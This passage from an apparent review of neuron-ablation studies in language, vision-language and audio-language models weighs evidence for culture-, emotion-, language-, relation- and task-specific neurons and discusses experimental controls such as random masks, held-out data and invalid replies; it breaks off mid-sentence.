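The self-effects vary a lot between cultures. In Pangea, the ConAct mask for Romania lowered accuracy on Romanian questions by 11.3 points, a net loss of 17 correct answers on 151 test questions. The mask for Ireland lowered accuracy on Irish questions by 8.6 points, a net loss of 14 correct answers on 163 questions. Several cultures had only about 100 test questions, so for them a change of five points is about five questions.

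Fragility also varies, so the b term in the model is a practical concern. Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen, ablation lowered accuracy for cultures such as Brazil and China whichever mask they applied. For Bulgaria and for the Amharic questions about Ethiopia, masks from any culture tended to raise accuracy. They attribute these gains to the removal of neurons that had been interfering with the right answers.

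Chance could also explain part of this pattern. Without a mask, Qwen got 60 per cent of the Bulgarian questions right in the half used to select neurons but only 50 per cent in the half used for testing. For the Amharic questions about Ethiopia, the figures were 55 and 43 per cent. If accuracy in the test half was low because many near-ties happened to produce wrong answers, almost any disturbance would correct some of them and raise accuracy. Any disturbance would tend to lower accuracy for a class whose starting accuracy was high by chance.

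The most noticeable exception to ConAct's small cross-effects has the same problem. The mask for Egypt lowers Qwen's accuracy on the Oromo questions about Ethiopia. The two classes might share neurons, for instance because their images show similar things. But Qwen's accuracy on the Oromo questions was 47 per cent in the selection half and 58 per cent in the test half, so some of the loss may occur with any mask. Comparing the Egypt mask with the other masks in the same column would test this.

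Two studies of text-only models suggest that such spillover depends on which cultures researchers compare. Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that neurons specific to one culture also support knowledge of related cultures. Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that they could alter the neurons for each of six cultures largely independently of the others. Most pairs in a list of 25 cultures from around the world are unrelated, so if only related cultures share neurons, the average cross-effect will be small even when some pairs share many.

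Zhao and colleagues conclude that culture-sensitive neurons exist and play an important role in how the models process cultural content. They acknowledge that pairing a country with a language is a crude substitute for culture, and that questions translated into English test something closer to visual knowledge about a place than to culture as people practise it in their own language. They also note that they examined only neurons in the language model's feed-forward blocks, and that the vision encoder or the modules connecting it to the language model may also respond to culture.

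### Emotions in three audio-language models

In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues used synthetic dialogues to test text models and reported distinct groups of neurons for six emotions. Some months later, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models that take speech as input also have such neurons.

Zhao and colleagues used recordings from IEMOCAP (dialogues performed by actors), MELD (scenes from a television series) and MSP-Podcast (podcast excerpts). Each experiment had five emotions: anger, joy, sadness, neutral speech, and either frustration (IEMOCAP) or surprise (MELD and MSP-Podcast). The test sets had 200 recordings per emotion for IEMOCAP and MELD and 500 for MSP-Podcast. The models heard a recording, read a numbered list of the five emotions and replied with a number. The researchers shuffled the list for every recording so that a preference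 for option 1 could not be mistaken for a preference for anger.

The next table shows the results, averaged over the three collections, for masks of 0.5 per cent of the neurons. Cells with two numbers give the self-effect first and then the average cross-effect.

| Model | Random mask | LAP | LAPE | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +0.32 | −7.62 / −7.33 | +1.04 / +0.04 | −13.09 / +0.19 | −13.50 / +1.75 |
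| Kimi-Audio | −0.51 | +0.27 / −0.55 | −0.81 / −0.92 | −13.63 / −1.27 | −11.65 / +0.44 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.13 | −34.62 / −35.30 | −6.49 / −1.88 | −15.17 / −1.96 | −14.63 / +0.70 |

With ConAct, the models lost between 11.65 and 14.63 points on the source emotion and became slightly more accurate on the others. These gaps are about three times as large as the best ones in the culture study, though the masks covered half the share of neurons. Emotions may be more localised than cultures, but the tasks also differ. Each question about Bulgaria has its own four options, none of them "Bulgaria", whereas the correct answer to every angry recording is "anger". A mask that only makes a model less likely to answer "anger" would lower accuracy on angry recordings and could raise it on others by preventing some incorrect "anger" answers.

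LAP's effect on Audio Flamingo 3 is by far the largest in the table, but it is not specific to the source emotion, which lost 34.6 points while the others lost 35.3. The masks cut the model's average accuracy from about 54 per cent to about 19, and guessing among five options would give 20. The model could no longer do the task, so there was hardly any accuracy left in which a difference between emotions could appear.

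Zhao and colleagues write that LAP and LAPE do not reliably separate the source emotion from the others. LAPE had some success in Audio Flamingo 3, though, where its gap of −4.61 was about as large as ConAct's gap for cultures in Qwen2.5-VL. Whether a result counts as selective therefore depends on both the size of the gap and how other rules perform in the same experiment.

Results again varied a good deal around the averages. ConAct's gap in Qwen2.5-Omni was −23.0 on MELD, −14.9 on IEMOCAP and −7.8 on MSP-Podcast, although the model's starting accuracy was similar on all three, between 45 and 48 per cent. On MELD, its average accuracy on the ablated emotion fell from 45 to about 26 per cent. Kimi-Audio's gaps varied much less, from −10.8 to −13.1. A single figure for how localised emotion is in Qwen2.5-Omni would therefore depend heavily on the choice of recordings.

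The neurons that MAD and ConAct selected were concentrated in the first layer, in layers 6 to 8 and in layers 19 to 22, with few in layers 15 to 18. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that different emotional states engage different depths of the network, because neutral speech deviated most from the common pattern. But in the culture study, the neurons selected in Qwen2.5-VL were also concentrated in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 all contain a version of Qwen2.5-7B. Emotions in speech and cultures in images have little in common, so the shared layers may reflect where firing probabilities vary most in that language model, whatever the input. In their published account of the culture study, Zhao and colleagues call the clustering "model-dependent".

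### Larger masks and smaller samples

Zhao and colleagues attribute the wider damage from larger masks to circuitry that several emotions share. The selector also produces such damage, because a larger mask includes lower-scoring neurons, which are less selective for the source emotion. Either way, the self-cross gap depends on the selector, class and mask size together, and the best mask size may differ between classes.

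*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* illustrates how much the size of the mask can matter. Each mask combines the neurons for all labels of a task, such as all the emotions. The other tasks are recognising animal sounds, the speaker's gender and the language. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on emotions fell by more than 10 per cent and stayed down once the mask reached 1,618 neurons, while the other tasks reached that point only at 71,812. In Audio Flamingo 3, the numbers were 5,862 and 180,203. A researcher who tried only a very large mask would have found damage on every task and missed the difference. Because the masks cover all emotions together, the gap between the thresholds is evidence that emotion can be separated from other tasks, but not that anger can be separated from sadness.

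In Qwen2.5-Omni, masks built from a modest number of correctly classified recordings per emotion had about the same effects as masks built from hundreds. This makes it unlikely that a few unusual recordings determined which neurons were selected.

### Masks from one dataset, tests on another

A stricter test is to apply a mask to recordings from a different collection. If the anger neurons responded only to the microphones or actors in IEMOCAP, ablating them should not specifically impair recognition of anger in podcasts.

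Zhao and colleagues moved masks between the three collections in all six directions, using Qwen2.5-Omni and ConAct. The diagonal pattern reappeared each time for emotions that both collections contain, so at least some of the neurons matter for an emotion in more than one kind of recording. The pattern's strength varied, and some transfers worked better in one direction than the other. Differences in speaking style, sound quality and how annotators assigned labels could all contribute to this.

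Neutral speech transferred worst, often with small effects or effects on the wrong emotions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may classify speech as neutral when it finds no evidence of another emotion. If so, there may be no set of neurons for neutrality that transfers between collections, and a selector that must still fill a mask for it will pick neurons tied to whatever distinguishes the neutral recordings in one collection.

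Successful transfer rules out explanations that apply to only one collection, but it could still result from features that accompany an emotion in every collection, such as the raised voices of angry actors, television characters and podcast guests.

### Amplifying the same neurons

Zhao and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They multiplied the gates of the selected neurons by 1 + α, where α is a positive number, instead of setting them to zero. This form of steering is predicted to raise accuracy on the source emotion.

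With ConAct's neurons, accuracy on the target emotion rose by 2.73 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 1.94 in Kimi-Audio and 3.35 in Audio Flamingo 3. MAD's neurons gave similar gains, and random neurons made almost no difference. Average accuracy on the other emotions fell slightly. Larger values of α increased both the gains and the effects on other emotions.

The gains are far smaller than the losses from ablation, but the two are not on the same scale. Steering by multiplication also mostly strengthens contributions that are already there, because a neuron's gate that is close to zero on a recording stays close to zero after multiplication.

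Zhao and colleagues say the symmetry between ablation and amplification strengthens the causal interpretation. It does show that the neurons can push the model's decisions in both directions. But amplification can, in their words, "bias predictions toward that emotion", and a model that answers "anger" more often will get more angry recordings right even if it detects anger no better than before. In a follow-up on models that produce speech, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) report that amplifying emotion neurons can also steer the emotion in the generated voice, so the effect is not limited to choosing from a list of labels.

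Steering towards the correct emotion requires knowing it in advance, so Zhao and colleagues tried three methods that don't need the correct label. One, called 2-Pass, has the model answer once and then amplifies the neurons for the emotion in that answer. Another amplifies the neurons for all emotions, and a third weights them by how active they currently are. The best average improvements were about one point in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, and none of the methods consistently helped Kimi-Audio.

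With 2-Pass, Kimi-Audio's accuracy on IEMOCAP fell from 64.6 to 60.6 per cent at α = 1, and by 2.6 points even at α = 0.1. This is odd, because if amplifying an emotion's neurons simply made the model favour that emotion, the second answer should nearly always match the first and accuracy should hardly change. Provided the options kept the same order in both passes, amplifying the neurons for the correct emotion must have turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The gain of about two points from targeted steering is therefore a net figure, and can include a fair number of recordings where the same neurons pushed the model away from the emotion they supposedly encode.

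Zhao and colleagues attribute the mixed results to competition between the neurons for different emotions, but note that they did not test this, for instance by amplifying the neurons for two emotions at once. They also did not examine attention or the components that combine audio with text. They conclude that all three models contain emotion-sensitive units, which offer a practical way to control the models. They warn against treating a model's judgement of a voice as a reliable guide to what the speaker feels.

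## Results in text-only models: languages, relations and tasks

In the emotion tests, every recording in a class has the same correct answer. Researchers studying text-only models have compared self-effects and cross-effects for other classes, including languages, types of fact and kinds of task, and have used other measures. The meaning of a selective pattern depends heavily on which classes and measures they choose.

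### Language neurons in LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues, who devised the low-entropy selector LAPE, computed firing probabilities from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each of seven languages. They set the selected neurons to zero and measured perplexity on another million tokens per language. Perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ)),

where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the text before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

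In LLaMA-2 7B, the large increases in perplexity occurred mostly when the deactivated neurons and the text belonged to the same language. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 showed similar patterns. The main exception was that deactivating Chinese neurons also raised perplexity on Japanese text, and vice versa. The two languages had about a quarter of their neurons in common, which Tang and colleagues attribute to their shared characters. If that is right, some "language neurons" respond to a script, which fits the claim in the title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

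Tang and colleagues also had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The first row below gives the scores without a mask, and the other rows give the changes from those scores.

| Mask | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
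| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

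The average self-effect is −1.39 and the average cross-effect −0.63, so the masks did nearly half as much damage to other languages as to their own. Each language's score fell most under its own mask. But the Spanish mask lowered French more than Spanish, the Japanese mask lowered Chinese more than Japanese, and the Vietnamese mask lowered both French and Spanish slightly more than Vietnamese. This is partly because some languages are more fragile than others. Masks from other languages lowered French by 0.97 points on average and Japanese by only 0.23, perhaps because Japanese started at 2.86 on a scale with a minimum of 1.

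In one example, the model with the Chinese mask was asked in Simplified Chinese to imagine standing on the summit of Mount Everest. It still described a climber's excitement, but in Traditional characters mixed with English. The mask had evidently left the model able to understand the question but unable to keep writing in Simplified Chinese.

The position of the language neurons also suggests that they help the model process input and produce output. In LLaMA-2 70B, the second layer contained about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 about 100 each, and each of the last four more than 1,000. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima et al., 2024) likewise found language neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared form and the late layers convert the result back into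 words.

### Can language neurons improve a weak language?

If a model needs certain neurons for Hindi, strengthening them might improve its Hindi. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* tested this idea with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. The researchers trained the models on English examples of a task and tested them in other languages. The two tasks were XNLI, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XQuAD, in which it answers questions about a passage.

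During the test, the researchers set the neurons for the tested language to a typical or high value for that language. With LAPE's neurons, Llama's best XNLI accuracy rose from 75.0 to 75.2 per cent in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 per cent in Urdu, but accuracy in Vietnamese only fell. Restricting training in the feed-forward blocks to the language neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons worked equally well.

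So a model can depend on certain neurons for a language without those neurons being what limits its performance. Llama may do worse in Urdu, for example, because it has learned too little about how Urdu expresses contradiction, and stronger activity in neurons that help it read Urdu wouldn't supply that knowledge. The failure therefore doesn't refute the ablation results, but it does count against the idea that a model's ability in a language is located in these neurons.

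The paper also reports that setting the neurons to zero raises perplexity without significantly reducing task performance. Its figures support this for XNLI, where LAPE's masks lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. On XQuAD, however, the share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 41 to 32 per cent in Vietnamese, from 38 to 23 in Hindi and from 56 to 33 in Chinese. Mistral Nemo's share fell even more in Vietnamese and Chinese.

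Zeroing the neurons picked by a second selector had little effect on XQuAD performance. This is weak evidence against language neurons, because the selector ranks neurons by how often their activation is high in one language, without comparing languages, so it can pick neurons that are equally active in every language. The neurons it picked were largely different from those picked by LAPE.

### Facts grouped by relation

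In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) grouped facts into twelve classes by the relation between a subject and an object. One class contained facts about who runs a company, such as "Jensen Huang is the CEO of NVIDIA", and another contained facts about which constellation a star belongs to. Each class had more than 300 facts.

The researchers held out 50 facts per relation for testing and turned the rest into prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They kept the prompts that LLaMA-2 answered correctly and ranked neurons by average precision, using prompts about other relations for comparison. They then set the top 3,000 to zero and counted an answer as correct if its first two tokens were right.

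Their "neurons" include more than hidden-layer coordinates. They count the two numbers that a gated neuron multiplies together as separate neurons, and they also count the coordinates of the block's output. The 7B model therefore has 835,584 neurons, and 3,000 neurons are 0.36 per cent of that total. When they chose only from the numbers that feed the gate, the results were similar to the main experiment's, but when they chose only from the other factor, performance on most relations hardly dropped. Zeroing either factor removes the same product, so the difference must come from which neurons were selected.

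For most relations, the matching mask clearly lowered accuracy on the held-out facts, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Some relations were much more sensitive than others. In the 7B model, switching off 50 neurons reduced accuracy on constellations from 80 to 50 per cent, but the model still got about 20 per cent of people's occupations right with 50,000 switched off.

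Liu and colleagues suspect that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons. If they are right, their conclusion that the neurons represent the relation independently of any entity would also be less certain. The held-out facts have new subjects but can share answers with the earlier facts, because different stars can belong to the same constellation. Some of the neurons could therefore promote the names of particular constellations, or constellation names in general, without representing the relation between a star and its constellation.

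### Spillover and improvement between relations

Liu and colleagues measured cross-effects as the share of the original accuracy that a mask removed. The mask for which sport a person plays strongly reduced accuracy on their playing position in both model sizes, but the reverse effect was weaker. A model may need to identify the sport before it can name a position. The mask for constellations also lowered accuracy on which continent a landmark is on, though these classes are less obviously related.

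Deactivating one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another relation. In the 7B model, five of the eleven masks for other relations improved accuracy on people's mothers. The mask for chief executives slightly improved accuracy on company headquarters in both models. The mask for a landmark's country improved accuracy on the landmark's continent in the 7B model but lowered it in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues infer that some neurons for one relation interfere with other relations.

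The small improvements are weak evidence for this. Each relation has only 50 test facts, and dividing by the original accuracy magnifies changes where that accuracy is low. If a model originally answered 10 of 50 questions correctly, one more correct answer would count as a 10 per cent improvement.

Larger masks also damaged more facts, but often only because they switched off both higher- and lower-ranked neurons. Across the twelve relations, 103 test facts survived the loss of the top 1,000 neurons but not of the top 3,000. When the researchers switched off only the additional 2,000, just 25 of those facts were lost. The other 78 were lost only when both groups were off, so a small effect from one mask can't show that its neurons play no part.

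The relation neurons were mostly in the middle layers, unlike language neurons. Liu and colleagues selected them with English prompts, but masking them usually lowered accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese too. In the 13B model, however, masking the neurons for a landmark's country eliminated correct answers in English but not in German.

The researchers then applied the method to eleven types of subject, such as people, stars and superheroes. They selected neurons with prompts such as "Lincoln has a", in which the subject largely determines what follows. Switching off 3,000 of these concept neurons sharply reduced accuracy on questions about Pokémon, superheroes and stars, but in the 13B model it barely changed accuracy for people and raised it for presidents. The questions about presidents all asked for dates, so the neurons may have held other knowledge about presidents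 that the test didn't require. The researchers measured the effect only on the concept used to select the neurons, so even the large losses do not show that the neurons are specific to that concept.

Some weak results may come from the researchers' choice of class. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* reports that facts about which company makes a product are too varied to share a strong set of neurons. Ablation had a substantially stronger effect when the class was limited to cars and their makers. The abstract also reports that relations remain entangled for reasons other than shared subjects, so narrower or cleaner classes may not remove every cross-effect.

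Studies of cultures in text models by Namazifard and Galke Poech and by Yamamoto et al. found a similar mix of separation and spillover. For emotions, Lee and colleagues varied the proportion of neurons they masked and the range of layers, and concluded from the changes in accuracy that the models process emotion in a complex way across many layers. They also identified distinct groups of neurons for six emotions, which is compatible with such distributed processing.

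### Neurons that every language uses

A model could have language-specific neurons and still rely mostly on neurons that all languages use. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, compared the two kinds in BLOOMZ-7B. For each question, they gave the model versions in ten languages and sorted the neurons by their activity at the last token. "All-shared" neurons were active in every language, "specific" neurons in exactly one, and "partial-shared" neurons in several but not all. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category across all questions.

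The table shows XNLI accuracy in per cent after they set each group to zero.

| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.8 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Partial-shared | 10.30% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Specific | 3.12% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Random | 5% | 53.2 | 42.2 | 50.9 |

The groups are not comparable, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that shared neurons matter far more. The "specific" group combines the neurons specific to each of the ten languages. When the question is in German, most of these neurons were active only in some other language, so switching them off removes little that the model was using at the last token. If the languages contribute equally, only about 0.3 per cent of all neurons are specific to German, whereas about thirty times as many are all-shared and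 therefore active in German by definition.

A second task in the study supports this explanation. The model read a made-up fact in English and answered a question about it in another language. Switching off 5 per cent of neurons at random lowered accuracy in Russian from 30.6 to 0.8 per cent, while switching off nearly as many "specific" neurons lowered it only to 30.4 per cent. Because switching off the "specific" neurons did so much less damage, most of them were probably inactive on the question.

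Deactivating the all-shared neurons cut XNLI accuracy in German to 3.5 per cent. Guessing would get about a third right, because XNLI has three possible answers, so the model had either mostly stopped giving valid answers or developed a strong tendency to give wrong ones. The all-shared neurons may be necessary for answering at all, so the loss of accuracy is little evidence about whether they handle meaning across languages.

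Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, made a fairer comparison across 20 models, from the first LLaMA to Gemma 3. They selected neurons whose removal substantially changed the model's output on text in a language. "Shared" neurons met this condition in all six languages tested, and "exclusive" neurons were the rest of each language's set. Each group contained roughly 0.3 per cent of a model's neurons. To compare them, the researchers divided the rise in perplexity by the number of neurons:

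importance = (rise from shared / number shared) ÷ (rise from exclusive / number exclusive).

Switching off either group severely damaged the models, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The relative importance of shared neurons tended to increase in newer models with better multilingual abilities. These results support Wang and colleagues' emphasis on shared neurons, but not the impression from their table that other neurons hardly matter.

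Even with this measure, a neuron that matters for five of the six languages counts as exclusive, so the exclusive group isn't truly language-specific. Dividing by the number of neurons also assumes that their effects are additive, and Liu and colleagues' 78 facts show that they often aren't.

### Mathematics, code and pruning

Researchers who want smaller models have run a similar test on whole tasks. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, used versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics or programming, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They compared average activation strength on the target task with that on two other tasks, answering questions about a passage and everyday dialogue:

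selectivity = (mean on target − mean on other tasks) / standard deviation.

They then removed neurons from the weight matrices, which has the same effect as permanently setting their activations to zero. Removing the most selective 10 per cent reduced accuracy on the target task to nearly zero. Removing the least selective 10 per cent reduced the larger mathematics model's accuracy only from 94.5 to 92.2 per cent. On the two other tasks, removing the least selective neurons reduced accuracy the most.

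The two masks therefore have opposite effects, which counts against the explanation that mathematics and programming are more fragile. But Siam and colleagues used different measures for the target task and the others. They scored mathematics by whether the final answer was right, and the other tasks by how similar the pruned model's answers were to the original model's. Similarity can stay high when an answer changes from "Paris" to "Lyon", so the damage to the other tasks may look smaller than it was.

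The choice of comparison tasks also limits what the result can show. Siam and colleagues left programming out of the comparison tasks for the mathematics models, and mathematics out of those for the programming models, because the two may draw on the same abilities. Neurons that look specific to mathematics could therefore support long chains of reasoning in general.

### When the class is itself the answer

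The same damaged model can score very differently on different measures. When *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* set the Chinese neurons in Mistral Nemo to a high value, none of the model's XQuAD answers exactly matched the correct one, but a score that gives credit for overlapping words fell only from 74.9 to 61.6. The larger mathematics model that Siam and colleagues tested still got 69 per cent of problems right after they removed the least selective 30 per cent of its neurons, although almost every response got stuck in an endless loop.

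Measures differ in strictness and in whether a model could lose points merely by becoming less likely to produce one kind of output. The table compares what counts as correct under each measure.

| Classes | Measure | Correct response within a class | Is the class the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Language of the generated text | Always the same language | Yes |
| Emotions in speech | Label accuracy | Always the same label | Yes |
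| Languages | Perplexity | Different words, all in one language | Partly |
| Relations | Factual accuracy | Different facts, usually of one type | Partly |
| Languages | XNLI accuracy | The same three labels in every language | No |
| Cultures in images | Multiple-choice accuracy | Different options for each question | No |

Perplexity measures more than understanding. Suppose a mask shifts half of a model's probability from French words to English words at every position, without changing its ranking of the French words. The model's perplexity on French text would double, even though its knowledge of French was intact. Factual accuracy has a milder form of this problem, because a model that became less likely to name countries would do worse on every question about which country a landmark is in.

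Tang and colleagues also raised the activity of language neurons in LLaMA-2. The share of its answers to Indonesian questions that were in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 per cent, but the score GPT-4 gave these answers rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. The language of an answer apparently had little effect on its score. The fall of 1.32 points when they switched off the Indonesian neurons is therefore unlikely to be due only to a change of language, and is better evidence of damaged ability than a measure of the output language would be.

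## Controls: random neurons, set size, held-out data and statistics

Even when masking neurons clearly damages an ability, the damage may have little to do with the concept. Removing any 5,000 neurons might have done as much harm. The selected neurons might be unusually active, or belong to a layer that every task depends on. Researchers use controls to rule out these explanations, but most controls rule out only one or two.

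### Random masks of equal size

The most common control is a random mask, which switches off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. It tests whether the number of neurons switched off explains the damage. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), researchers switched off 5,228 neurons tied to grammatical categories, about 1.1 per cent of the model's neurons. This changed the grammatical category of the model's predicted next word in 41 per cent of cases on average, compared with 3.6 per cent for the random mask, so the number of neurons switched off doesn't explain the difference.

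*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) describes models damaged to imitate how people with aphasia, a language disorder, name pictures. Damaging random units matched the patients' overall patterns as well as damaging the same number of units picked by a selector. The match is therefore no evidence that the selected units have a special role in naming.

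Beating a random mask is a low bar, because selected neurons differ from average ones in more than their preference for a class.

### Matching more than the number of neurons

Selected neurons often cluster in a few layers, and some layers are more sensitive than others. A layer-matched random mask takes as many neurons from each layer as the selected mask does, so it can rule out the explanation that masking any neurons in those layers would have had the same effect. The grammar study matched its random neurons in this way. In the emotion study, Zhao and colleagues drew random neurons from all layers, because a layer-matched version had similar effects in pilot tests and took more computation.

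Comparing selected components with random ones from the same layers tells us little when the effect of switching off random components varies widely. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested attention heads, which work in parallel inside an attention block. When Pythia 1B had to continue sequences such as the days of the week, switching off the five selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 points. Switching off random heads from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5 points, so a 38-point loss is well within the range expected by chance. Xu warns that this control varies a lot when the selected heads are in the first layers, which process the input embeddings.

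The kind of unit removed can matter as well as the layer. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, counted rows and columns of both feed-forward and attention matrices as neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they removed 1,077 random units from the matrices that compute attention keys, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75 to 63 per cent. When they removed the same number from a feed-forward matrix, accuracy was 76 per cent. A mask that mixes kinds of unit, like the relation masks of Liu and colleagues, therefore needs a random control mask with the same mixture. This problem doesn't arise if all the neurons come from the hidden layer.

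Ji and colleagues also removed the same number of units with the largest weights. Accuracy on the mathematics test fell to 11 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for units drawn at random from the whole model. They had chosen these units without regard to any subject, so large units can cause heavy damage whatever they respond to. (A few critical neurons can do even more harm.)

Researchers can control for this by matching how much a mask removes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a procedure for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable units. The researchers add other features in random order until the vector these contribute to the residual stream is about as long as the vector from the features under test. For a mask M of hidden-layer neurons, the corresponding length at one token position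 is

‖Σ gₙ · vₙ · wₙ‖, with n running over the neurons in M.

If two masks remove vectors of equal norm and only one impairs recognition of anger, the amount removed can't explain the difference. When the selected neurons are unusually active, a control set matched on norm will need more neurons than the selected set, so it can supplement but not replace a control with the same number of neurons.

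Masks can also be matched for the general damage they do, which matters because a difficult task may fail before an easy one whatever is wrong with the model. In their study of negative activations, Kong and colleagues matched the larger intervention in this way, enlarging it until perplexity rose as much as with their 1 per cent of neurons. In Llama, the 1 per cent caused more prediction errors than this control on determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs, but not on nouns or main verbs, a pattern that general damage doesn't explain.

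*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares damaged models with recordings of brain activity. According to the paper, its random masks made general damage a less likely explanation for its results but did not rule it out. To rule it out, the paper suggests varying the amount of damage and comparing masks that harm the model's language ability equally.

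### Masks from other classes

Matching control neurons to the selected neurons property by property is laborious and may miss some properties that matter. Using masks from other classes as controls avoids much of this work. For example, the same selector produces the anger and sadness masks, and both are the same size. If the selector tends to favour highly active neurons or early layers, it should do so for both.

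Masks from other emotions are a much stricter control than random masks, as the LAP results on Audio Flamingo 3 show. The LAP masks reduced the model to guessing, while random masks did almost no damage, so a study with only random masks could have reported a dramatic success. Only the comparison with masks from other emotions showed that the damage did not depend on which emotion a mask came from.

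Masks from one selector can still differ in strength, so researchers need the whole matrix. Even then, they can't rule out that the effects come from accompanying features, such as a raised voice, or from response bias, which is a tendency to give or avoid an answer whatever the input.

Researchers could also divide the recordings into groups with the same mixture of emotions and run the selector on each group to build a mask. Ablating these masks would show how much damage comes from removing the kinds of neuron the selector tends to pick, even when no concept connects them. *Calibrated concept profiles* reports a similar check on selection, in which the researcher shuffled the labels of the prompts. The neurons' response to the real labels was typically about ten times as large as the 95th percentile of the responses to shuffled ones.

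### Separate data for selection and testing

A selector compares hundreds of thousands of neurons, so some will differ between classes by chance. If none of the roughly 530,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B truly responded more to one culture than to others, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about 26,500 of them, five times as many as one mask contains.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this error. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found apparent responses to emotions in its brain. The paper collects similar false findings from language models with random weights.

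Neurons selected by chance may respond to peculiarities of the recordings used to select them, so ablating them could impair the model only on those recordings. Testing on new recordings, as both the culture study and the emotion study did, excludes this explanation. But if researchers split one collection at random, the same speaker or microphone can appear in both parts.

Testing on a different collection avoids this, as in the emotion study's transfers between speech collections. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selected language neurons using one sample of Wikipedia, then tested them on another sample and on FLORES+, a translation benchmark. Per neuron, they raised the prediction error on the matching language 4.9 times as much as LAPE's neurons did on Wikipedia and 5.4 times as much on FLORES+, so the advantage wasn't limited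 to encyclopedia articles.

The same study shows why comparisons between selectors need equal mask sizes. LAPE picked 4,587 neurons and the new method 2,972. Dividing the damage by the number of neurons corrects for this difference only if every neuron adds the same amount, so the researchers also compared all methods using equal numbers of neurons, at several sizes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the new method's ratio of self-effects to cross-effects was still four to eight times LAPE's.

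Test data must also not be used to choose the mask. Trying ten mask sizes on the test recordings and reporting the one with the largest self-cross gap will tend to exaggerate the gap. A third set of recordings, used only for such choices, prevents this.

### Unreadable answers

A model that stops giving readable answers loses accuracy even if it still recognises every emotion. In the emotion study, Zhao and colleagues took the last valid option number in each reply, because a model may mention alternatives before it decides. If they found none, they looked for a number written as a word, and then for the name of an emotion. They marked any other reply as invalid.

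Such rules prevent harmless changes in format from counting as errors, but they don't help when a reply contains no answer. Researchers therefore need to report the share of invalid replies for every mask and class. If the anger mask made the model's replies to angry recordings unreadable and left the others intact, readers who saw only the accuracy could mistake this for a selective loss of anger recognition.

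### A worked case: from two neurons to half a million

Lin, Yang and colleagues combined many of these controls in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (October 2026). They asked how a model whose language part first learned from text alone comes to recognise emotions, animal sounds, a speaker's gender and the language spoken. They hypothesised that it uses the same neurons for the sound of an angry voice as for a written description of one.

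For each label, they ran the model on recordings and, separately, on five descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry". They averaged each neuron's activation over token positions and inputs, and scored the neuron by

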